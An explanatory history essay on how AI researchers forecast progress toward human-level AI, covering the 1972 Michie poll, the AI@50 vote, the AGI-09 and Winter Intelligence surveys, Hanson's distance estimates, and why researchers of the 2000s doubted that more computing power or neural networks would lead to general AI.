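# How experts forecast AI progress from 2004 to the 2020s, and how their doubts about scaling were revised

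## What was being forecast, and what had the field learned by 2004?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people do with their minds, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Since the field began in the mid-1950s, its researchers have been forecasting its future, especially when machines would match people. Between about 2004 and 2010, a period informally called the "doldrums", most of them expected useful tools for particular jobs, thought human-level machines were many decades away, and did not believe that faster computers would bring such machines much closer. From 2012 on, a run of results led many researchers to change some of these views.

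### Neural networks, compute and general AI

Most of those results came from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes on a result. The strengths of the connections are the network's parameters, and adjusting one changes the output slightly. Training sets the parameters. To train a network to read the handwritten amounts on cheques, for example, developers give it thousands of handwritten digits along with the right answers, and after each error an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The idea is as old as the field. The Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, a historical column in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

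Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding two numbers. Scaling means improving a learning system by giving it more compute, training data and parameters, with little change to its design.

A satnav is narrow AI because it does one job and won't learn to write letters however much it is used. General AI would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. It would be like a good office assistant, who books travel, drafts letters and learns the new accounting program when the firm buys one.

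With these terms it is possible to separate three claims that arguments about AI often run together:

1. Neural networks work on hard practical tasks.
2. Their performance improves predictably with scale.
3. Scaling is enough for general AI.

In 1996, neural networks from Bell Labs went into commercial cheque-reading machines. A bank manager whose customers' cheques were read this way had good grounds to believe that neural networks worked on a hard practical task. She might also have granted that a larger network with more examples would misread fewer digits, and even that an engineer could predict how the error rate would fall. She could have believed all this and still, without contradicting herself, doubted that enough digits and hardware would produce a machine able to run the bank. To expect such a machine, she would also have had to believe that more of the same training would supply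 the missing abilities, such as planning or picking up a new job from a few instructions.

Conversely, scaling might be enough for general AI even if progress comes in jumps that nobody can predict. So when a researcher drops their doubts about neural networks, it matters a good deal which claim they now accept.

### What a forecast can look like

The simplest kind of forecast is a single date. The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made forecasts of this and other kinds. His guesses appear in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a review for which Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went back to the original sources to read old AI predictions in context. In 1962, Good guessed that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978. A date like that is easy to check, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster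 was.

In 1965 Good instead gave a probability by a date. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century, meaning a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Nobody did, but one miss does not refute a forecaster who said 60%, because such a forecaster expects to miss four times in ten. Only a long run of forecasts can show calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and people who forecast general AI rarely make enough forecasts to test this. By 1970 Good had moved his central guess to about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his guess from eight years before.

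A forecaster can also avoid being wrong by giving a very wide range. John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford AI project, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that these would take "five to 500 years". He was probably being honest, but a range that wide is almost useless for planning.

Among AI forecasters, a timeline usually means the year by which someone thinks a stated level of AI is 50% likely. Surveys usually summarize these years by their median, which is the middle answer when they are ordered from earliest to latest. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it hides disagreement. A group that unanimously says 50 years can have the same median as a group whose answers range from 10 years to never.

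Finally, some forecasters extend a trend. They take something that has grown steadily, such as the speed of computers, and calculate when it will reach a level that seems sufficient, such as an estimate of the brain's processing power. The arithmetic is often sound, but the assumption that the ability will arrive once that level is reached is risky.

### The first optimism and its retelling

The founders' optimism was real, and Muehlhauser puts its peak between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Part of the reason was that a number of early researchers believed that anyone who fully understood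 great chess playing would also understand human thought. They also expected to find out fairly soon how the mind works.

The best-known quotations have been exaggerated in retelling. Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able within twenty years to do "any work that a man can do", but he went on to describe the jobs that people would keep, including work with earth-moving equipment and services where the customer wants a human face. The most extreme prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that attributed it to Minsky. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

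This only partly rehabilitates Simon. His point about jobs was economic, about where people would keep a relative advantage, but that does not excuse the technical claim in the same passage. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes him promising in the same year that the technical means to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" would exist in much less than 25 years, a forecast that failed on any reading.

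Not everyone shared the founders' optimism. Claude Shannon, who created information theory and took part in the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for optimism at a 1961 panel and told them he was not converted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the day in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser, who admits he has the benefit of hindsight, judges the report largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. The vast majority of early AI publications gave no timescale. Optimists had more reason than doubters to publish a date, so a collection of published predictions will overrepresent optimists.

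### The 1972 survey

A survey corrects for some of this, and one exists. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. It asked how many years remained before a computing system would show "intelligence at adult human level". As Muehlhauser gives the results, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50. (The shares add up to 101, presumably through rounding.)

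*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median forecast in the 1972 survey at fifty years, which pointed to 2022, and notes that nearly all later surveys gave a shorter wait, typically thirty to forty years. The researchers surveyed in 1972 were not wildly optimistic as a group. Contrary to the joke that AI researchers have always said "twenty years", only about a quarter of them gave that answer, which turned out to be wrong.

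The poll is not strong evidence for much more than that. It seems to have offered only five possible answers, and Grace points out that a person who thought thirty-five years may have had to tick fifty. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI timelines, says in its summary *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Michie told his readers that no objective basis for such predictions existed and that he could only record samples of opinion. He also identified inductive generalisation, the step from examples to a general rule, as the weak point of the research of his day, and considered it both the most interesting ability and the least understood. Training a neural network is meant to supply this ability.

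In a second study from the same period, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts when particular products would exist as prototypes and when they would reach the market. The paper described machines as "still remote" from anything as complex as human thought.

### Money, expert systems and the winter

By then funding was becoming harder to get. In 1966 an official American committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that the British government used to justify withdrawing most of its support for AI. In the same year the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, the field's largest funder, from paying for work without a direct military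 use. Many histories refer to the period that followed as the first "AI winter".

The *Communications of the ACM* column disputes this with membership figures. The American computing society's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years for the field. Perhaps both accounts are right, and a few famous laboratories lost easy funding while many newcomers joined the wider field. Membership measures interest in AI, but it is weak evidence of what researchers expected. The histories that Muehlhauser consulted agree that by the early or mid-1970s, most researchers had understood that general AI would be very hard and had become wary of promising it.

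One problem researchers had run into was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by searching through possibilities does well on small examples but fails on real ones, because the possibilities multiply at every step. Researchers at the time responded by writing in human knowledge that ruled out most of the possibilities. This could work well, as it did in DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In Michie's account, one ether had 11,428,365 candidate structures. The program's stored chemistry and one type of measurement cut them to 22,366, and a second type left only one. DENDRAL outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compound.

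Programs of this kind, called expert systems, became an industry in the 1980s. One that configured customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI business grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about such narrow commercial products and had little to do with general AI. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, he found only three predictions of human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992, all based on extending trends in computer power. The collection is a poor sample, as he acknowledges, because about 70% of it comes from three groups of people. But press coverage from the time also supports his view. Even an enthusiastic 1982 article in *Fortune* ended by warning of the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is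 the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine.

Researchers who remembered the 1960s were uneasy. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a panel at the main American AI conference of 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years in which government programmes fail, companies lose interest, funding dries up and everybody hurriedly renames their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier that he could solve his research problems in ten years. He had not solved them, and he now wondered whether fifty years would be enough. The panellist from the Pentagon agency expected government funding to continue.

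McDermott did not think his worst case, or even a milder version of it, was likely, but much of the worst case happened. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* places the "real AI Winter" in the late 1980s. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, grants became scarcer, and in the 1990s companies sold the same rule-based software as "business logic". So even a researcher who could describe the bust in detail and wanted to prevent it underestimated its probability.

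Neural networks had a separate history, mostly outside AI departments. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers removed this limit, but researchers then needed a way to work out which connections had caused an error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Williams demonstrated a solution, backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate each connection's contribution. The Bell Labs cheque reader was its first high-profile success. But the method needed a lot of data and computing power, and neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

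Most of the field learned from this to set more modest goals. Rodney Brooks, who would later head MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1991 that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence, and that he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems". There was good reason for the retreat. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes how methods that impressed on toy problems had repeatedly failed to scale up to practical ones. The extent of the caution is harder to establish, because Muehlhauser could find no other survey of experts on human-level AI after the 1972 poll until 2005.

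## What did AI researchers expect between 2004 and 2010?

By 2004, AI researchers had retreated so far into specialised problems that the field's founders were complaining publicly. Minsky said at Boston University in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", and he regretted the years graduate students spent soldering small robots. McCarthy wrote in *AI Magazine* in 2005 that human-level AI was still the long-term goal and that near-term applications should not dominate research. In the same magazine, Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had worked on the early robot Shakey, proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human jobs that a machine could do.

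Their description seems right, although all three were veterans whose own approaches had lost ground, so they were hardly neutral. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) wrote in *How long until human-level AI?* that the old goal now took up "only a fraction of the field's efforts". The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that general AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research. A researcher who spends a career on speech recognition, for example, has little reason to form a view on when machines will match people at everything, which is partly why there is so little evidence for these years.

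### The vote at Dartmouth in 2006

The first survey after the thirty-year gap dates from 2005. Its 26 respondents came from technology fields, and their median answer was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*.

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark the anniversary of the 1956 workshop. Participants used wireless handsets to answer multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the results, but Müller, who had taken part, and Bostrom later obtained them. One question was when machines would first "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Only 19% of the 123 votes were for a date within 50 years: 6 for within 10 years, 3 for 11 to 25 years and 14 for 26 to 50 years. Another 50 votes were for more than 50 years, and the remaining 50 were for never.

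The wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. On a plain reading, two in five of those at the anniversary celebration voted against the field's founding idea.

That reading needs caution, partly because the voters included several dozen students on Pentagon grants as well as well-known researchers. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that Muehlhauser suspected that many respondents were students and that some took the question to be partly about consciousness. Another vote from the same day supports the second suspicion. When the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters chose "never". If the same people were in the room for both votes, then at least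 22 of the 50 who had said "never" to the first question gave a date here, even if all 13 who skipped this question were among those 50. Those 22 must have thought that "every other aspect of human intelligence" included something more than thought, or that understanding how to build such a machine did not guarantee that anybody would.

The veterans of 1956 disagreed just as widely when asked at the conference about the next fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge expected computers to plan better and incorporate feelings, but still fall short of people. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination, while Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the most confident. He predicted that within 25 years a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing well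 enough to be taken for a person. Many in the audience disagreed with him.

Despite its faults, this is the best single piece of evidence about the wider field, because people could attend without being interested in forecasting general AI.

### The AAAI panel

Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics. The members corresponded for several months and met in California in February 2009.

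Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's two chairs, summarised its discussion that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panellists were enthusiastic about AI's benefits for healthcare, transport, education and science. They were sceptical that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs also reported that AI scientists openly called progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace", although more and more applications were reaching the real world.

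The summary contains no vote and no dates, so it is limited evidence about timelines. A panellist could have doubted the intelligence explosion and still expected human-level machines by 2040, if they thought those machines would then improve slowly. The panel does show that a group of leading researchers, asked to think about the long term, saw nothing urgent in it. About five years later, Bart Selman of Cornell, the other chair, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that the warnings about risk had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist.

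### Polls of people already interested in general AI

Three more polls produced dates, but their respondents had chosen to attend a meeting on the subject or to answer questions about it. Baum and colleagues surveyed participants at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held in Washington in March 2009. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reported the results of a paper questionnaire from the Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011. Alexander Kruel, a blogger, interviewed 37 people by email from 2011, and 20 of them gave complete numerical answers, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Respondents in all three polls gave the years by which they thought success was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the table shows the medians.

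| Poll | Answers | What machines would have to do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | Substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 20 | Roughly match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

The 21 respondents at AGI-09 included six doctoral students and a patent attorney, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people who attend such a conference are probably highly selected for optimism. For other milestones, the respondents' median dates were 2030 for solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of about nine) and 2045 for scientific work worthy of a Nobel prize. Individuals disagreed about the order. One respondent,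 quoted in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), pointed out that a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. This warning applies to milestones in general, because whoever sets one has to guess in advance what a machine would need to reach it.

One question in the same questionnaire comes close to the third claim, that scaling is enough for general AI. Baum and colleagues asked how the dates would change if the field received $100 billion a year, and most respondents moved them by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Some even expected the money to slow progress by turning scholars into administrators. The questionnaire didn't ask what the money would buy, so the answers can't be read as a judgment on compute.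 Because of a typing error, some respondents also saw a figure of $1 billion, so their answers don't show what they thought of the larger sum. Still, few of these unusually optimistic respondents saw resources as the bottleneck.

The Winter Intelligence group was more mixed, with eight people from AI and robotics, eight from computer science and engineering, six philosophers and a few from other fields. About 41% of those attending returned the form. Half of the dates given for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2080, the latest was 3050, and two people thought it impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". They also asked whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median estimate was a 64.5% chance, and Watson won.

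*Interview series on risks from AI*, published on LessWrong, the community blog Kruel was writing for, describes his procedure. His email was headed "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence", and anyone who found the topic silly could delete it. Pat Hayes, a well-known AI researcher, replied even though he put the chance of human extinction from badly built AI at zero and called the idea ludicrous. The interviewees also included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, whose forecast was unusual enough to need separate treatment.

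Kruel's median of 2035 is the earliest in the table, but he also set the lowest bar, because matching people "perhaps unevenly" at four technical subjects leaves out most of what people do. Nilsson changed the question to when AI would do "around 80%" of human jobs as well as people or better, according to a comment on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* that quotes him. This is close to the measure he had proposed in 2005. The gap between 2035 and 2050 may be due as much to how the questions were worded as to who answered them.

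### Hanson's question about distance

Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked researchers to estimate past progress instead of a date for human-level AI. In August 2012 he went back to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a specialty he had worked in two decades before. He asked people who had been in the field for twenty years how much of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability it had covered in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson gave his own answer as 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and reported that the few others he asked roughly agreed. Later that year Melanie Mitchell gave him 5% for analogical reasoning and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, again without acceleration.

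To get from shares to years, divide 20 by the share covered, which gives the length of the whole journey, and then subtract the 20 years already travelled:

years still to go = 20 ÷ share covered − 20

| Share covered in 20 years | Whole journey | Still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 years | 80 years |
| 10% | 200 years | 180 years |
| 5% | 400 years | 380 years |
| 1% | 2,000 years | 1,980 years |

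Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. He kept collecting answers until 2017, from about fifteen people in all, and AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts them into a median wait of 372 years from 2020. A single answer from 2012, that the field had come 5% of the way in 20 years, implies the same wait, because the remaining 95% would take 380 years at that rate and eight of those had passed by 2020.

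The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that experts can judge what percentage of the way their field has come towards an ability nobody has built. Small differences in that estimate change the result greatly, as the table shows, and experts gave different answers. In 2013 Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, while Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. AI Impacts also has to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, although some subfields may not matter and others may not exist yet.

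The estimate depends even more on the assumption of a constant pace. If a subfield covered 5% of the distance in the first twenty years and its speed then doubled every twenty years, it would cover 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three periods. It would finish early in the fourth, about 66 years from the start of the forecast instead of 380. The experts of 2012 reported no acceleration, so Hanson had reason to assume none. But steady progress in the past is weak evidence about the next century, and when AI Impacts asked a larger group a similar question in 2016, the implied wait was only 36 years.

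I find the predicted dates hard to reconcile with the estimates of remaining distance, because they came from overlapping groups of people. Shanahan gave his 10% estimate, which implies 180 more years at the old pace, at an AGI conference in December 2012. A poll of people who had attended that conference produced a median date of 2040. Perhaps those who named a date expected a breakthrough that would make the old pace irrelevant, or perhaps they did not consider the old pace at all.

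### The standing of neural networks

These polls contain little about neural networks. The AGI-09 questionnaire listed them among eight techniques for building general AI, but no single technique won strong support. Probability theory received the most, and most respondents preferred to combine several techniques.

In machine learning, many researchers favoured other methods over neural networks. One was the support vector machine, which separates two categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training always reached the same best solution, whereas a neural network's result depended on its starting point and on considerable skill in training it. Networks with many layers were especially hard to train.

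A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays for scientists in different places to meet and work together, began a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton, by then at the University of Toronto, led it. Its members included Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Yann LeCun, who had worked on the Bell Labs cheque reader. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way of training a deep network one layer at a time. Each layer learned to represent the output of the layer below, and then the whole network was adjusted.

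Members of the group later recalled that reviewers had rejected papers for being about neural networks, and that in 2007 the organizers of the main conference on the subject turned down their proposal for a workshop on deep learning, so they held their own meeting alongside it. These recollections come from people who turned out to be right, and such stories tend to become exaggerated over time. Still, Hinton and Osindero presented their more powerful networks at AI@50, where participants openly debated the usefulness of neural networks. *Science* also published a paper by Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov on deep networks in the same month that the layer-by-layer method appeared, or soon after.

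Selman, who was outside the group, also remembered that many researchers had "moved away from neural nets" and that nobody had predicted the later advance. But when Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level machines, 39.6% of respondents included neural networks, not far below the 47.9% who included cognitive science.

### Search, translation and driverless cars

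"Doldrums" is a poor description of applied work in this period. When Hanson presented a paper on probability at a leading AI conference in 1991, somebody asked him how it could be AI, since it used maths. By 2012 he found the mathematical approach fully accepted. At AI@50 Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, said statistics had taken over his area "because it works".

In machine translation, for example, researchers gave a program many documents that people had already translated, rather than writing rules of grammar. The program counted which phrases tended to correspond and used the counts to choose the most likely translation of a new sentence. Peter Norvig of Google told the conference that this now worked reasonably well between Arabic and English, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. He saw similar promise in searching the huge amount of text on the web. More data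 improved the results, but the methods were mostly not neural networks.

Robots improved quickly too. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered a prize for a driverless race across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, led by Stanley, the car Thrun's team had built at Stanford. Two years later six teams completed a contest in mock city traffic.

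AI was progressing steadily, but researchers of the time had no obvious reason to shorten their timelines for general AI, which could still seem a very long way off. Selman later said that Stanley drove "blind", because robots could not yet recognise what was around them. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% relevant to what mattered in the video. Hanson knew how hard the problem was and called this "actually pretty impressive".

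### Whose expectations are missing

The Dartmouth vote and the three later polls produced 199 sets of answers in total, some from the same people. Müller and Bostrom note a significant overlap between the AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence groups, and Sandberg and Bostrom suspected that some of their respondents had come in groups with similar views. Averaging the polls would not correct for these problems, since three of the four drew on people with an unusual interest in general AI.

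The published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined have the same weakness, since 23 of them came from Kruel's interviews. Contractors collected the forecasts while working with the institute that had created LessWrong, the site where most of those interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning might have found a rather different set.

Most researchers published no forecast, for reasons that are unclear. Some presumably thought general AI was too remote to discuss, while others may have found the question too vague or remembered Simon's failed forecasts. The polls of enthusiasts probably give earlier dates than the whole field would have given, but nobody asked a representative sample of AI researchers between 2004 and 2010, so the size of the difference is unknown.

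## Why did most researchers doubt that more computing power would lead to general AI?

Few of the enthusiasts polled at AGI-09 saw resources as the main obstacle to general AI, and computing power had already grown enormously without producing it. Sara Hooker, then at Google, reports in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Over the same period, most of the field set aside the goal of general AI.

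Researchers had several reasons to think that another thousandfold gain in computing power would change little. Some were reasons to distrust neural networks, while others applied to any method, so a result that refuted one did not necessarily refute the rest.

### Missing ideas

The most common reason was the belief that AI needed new fundamental ideas. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers held this belief, and that because new ideas were needed, nobody could predict when human-level machines would arrive (McCarthy, 2007). Some people thought that much faster computers were needed too. McCarthy himself thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

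McCarthy argued that speed and memory could hardly explain which abilities computers had. A very limited computer can repeat a longer string of digits than a child can, and some programs had abilities that children develop only in their teens, but programs still lacked some abilities of two-year-olds. Programs could do tasks their designers understood well enough to write down. If a machine needed a huge amount of calculation to match a person, McCarthy took this as proof that its designers did not understand the task. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level through this kind of calculation. Programs were still very bad at Go, in which people divide the board into smaller fights and then consider how these affect each other.

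Simple arithmetic supports him. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that tries every continuation has to examine about 35 times as many positions for each further move it looks ahead. Looking two moves further, one by each player, multiplies the work by 35 × 35, or 1,225. Thirty years of faster processors would not quite have been enough to do that extra work in the same time. A good rule for deciding which moves to ignore could help more than the faster processors.

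Outsiders also doubted that more computing power would be enough. In the mid-2000s, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who later became known for defending scaling, read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who held that enough computing power would lead people to the right network design. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalled thinking that algorithms required deep insight and that it was "magical thinking" to expect that buying the computers would also bring advanced AI.

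Speech recognition was already a counterexample. Linguists used pairs such as "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" to show how much a computer would have to know about the world to parse English, since only somebody who knows that fruit flies exist can tell what "flies" means in the second. Communications of the ACM describes how IBM avoided this problem from the 1970s on. Its researchers used a large body of text to estimate which words tend to follow which, and chose the most likely transcription. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had made machine-readable while defending itself in antitrust cases. The group's director, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

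In hindsight, image recognition is another example. By 1989 researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns at every position in an image. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson 2024), a history based on 45 interviews and 90,000 papers, reports that one of these networks had nearly the same design as AlexNet, which won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012. The main idea was already in print, and researchers had mostly lacked computing power and data. But McCarthy's claim was about general AI, so the speech and image examples can't settle it. He did underestimate how hard it is to tell whether a field lacks ideas or the means to test them.

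### Networks that would not train

The doubts about neural networks were more technical. Training a network is like moving downhill through a landscape in which each location is one setting of the network's parameters and the height is its error. Training starts at a random location, then repeatedly computes the slope and takes a small step downhill. It can end up in a local minimum, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as a point where the error is lower than at every point nearby. The slope there is zero, so training stops, even though there may be a much deeper valley elsewhere.

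Networks with many layers also had a vanishing gradient problem. To find the slope for a connection in an early layer, backpropagation multiplies one factor for each layer above it. With the S-shaped response that most networks then used, each unit contributes at most 0.25 to that product. After ten layers, the slope shrinks to about one millionth (0.25¹⁰) unless large connection strengths make up for it. As a result, the first layers hardly change from their random starting values while the last layers learn.

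Support vector machines avoided both problems, because their error landscape has a single valley. Engineers also helped them by replacing a photograph's raw pixels with hand-designed features, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. The early layers of a neural network would have had to learn something similar from examples, so the hand-designed features made a big difference when there were only a few thousand labelled photographs. By 2000 the organisers of the main neural-network conference had noticed that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted, while those about support vector machines were more likely.

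The worry about local minima was probably exaggerated. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, pointed out that a flat spot in the error landscape is a local minimum only if every direction from it leads up. If each direction were equally likely to lead up or down, about one flat spot in a million would be a minimum with 20 parameters, and practically none would be with thousands. Directions are more likely to lead up where the error is already low, so the minima that do exist tend to be nearly as good as the best one. Most other flat spots are saddle points, where some directions lead up and others lead down. The landscape around them can be so level that training becomes very slow and seems to have reached a minimum. The theory comes from random landscapes, but Dauphin and colleagues found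 the same pattern in small networks that they trained on shrunken images.

Researchers still disagree about how local minima and saddle points affect training. The experiments in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) found no evidence that either slowed it, and *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) treats which is worse as an open question.

Practical results are better evidence that the difficulty was not fundamental. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, got the best performance on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with neural networks when these were out of fashion. They considered it most important to make the training set as large as possible, and did so by adding distorted copies of the digits. *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten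 Digit Recognition* (2010) then reported an error rate of 0.35%, or 35 mistakes in 10,000 test digits. Its networks had many layers and many units, and were trained with ordinary backpropagation on distorted images, using graphics cards for speed.

Digits are small and come in only ten kinds, so a sceptic could discount success in recognising them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* cites a 2011 contest in recognising traffic signs, in which convolutional networks did twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival program. Schmidhuber's own group had built the networks, so he had a stake in the account. By the end of 2011 there was little reason left to think that neural networks could not work on hard practical tasks, but most of the field had not noticed.

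### Processors stopped getting faster

In the mid-2000s, computing power became harder to increase. For decades manufacturers had made transistors smaller, and smaller transistors used proportionally less power, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. This let manufacturers raise the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, without overheating the chip. The relationship broke down in about 2006, and clock speeds levelled off at a few billion steps per second. People could no longer count on their programs running twice as fast every couple of years.

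Manufacturers could still run more processors in parallel, but this helps only with work that divides into independent parts. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that parallelism "presents no advantages" in itself and makes machines awkward to program. This was fair for the programs he knew best, because when each step of a logical deduction depends on the one before, a thousand processors are hardly faster than one.

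The work of training a neural network is very easy to divide, because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a processor can calculate each entry of the result without waiting for the others. Graphics cards, developed for video games and films, do many such calculations at once. Koch and Peterson credit Andrew Ng and his students with demonstrating in 2007 that these cards greatly speed up training, while Hooker cites attempts going back to 2004. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores for a network that recognised cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

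The doubters were right about single processors, but this did not limit the kind of calculation that mattered. They could hardly have predicted this in 2006, because the solution came from the games market and suited a method that most of them had dismissed.

### Failed promises and lost money

The field had already tried buying computing power. When Japan began a ten-year programme in the 1980s to build supercomputers for future AI, DARPA responded with a $1 billion initiative. Neither produced general AI, and funding dried up when expert systems disappointed their buyers. John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition at the time, told Koch and Peterson that "AI" became "a dirty word, because of overhyping". Anyone who proposed another large hardware purchase in 2005 would have been repeating an approach that people in the field remembered failing.

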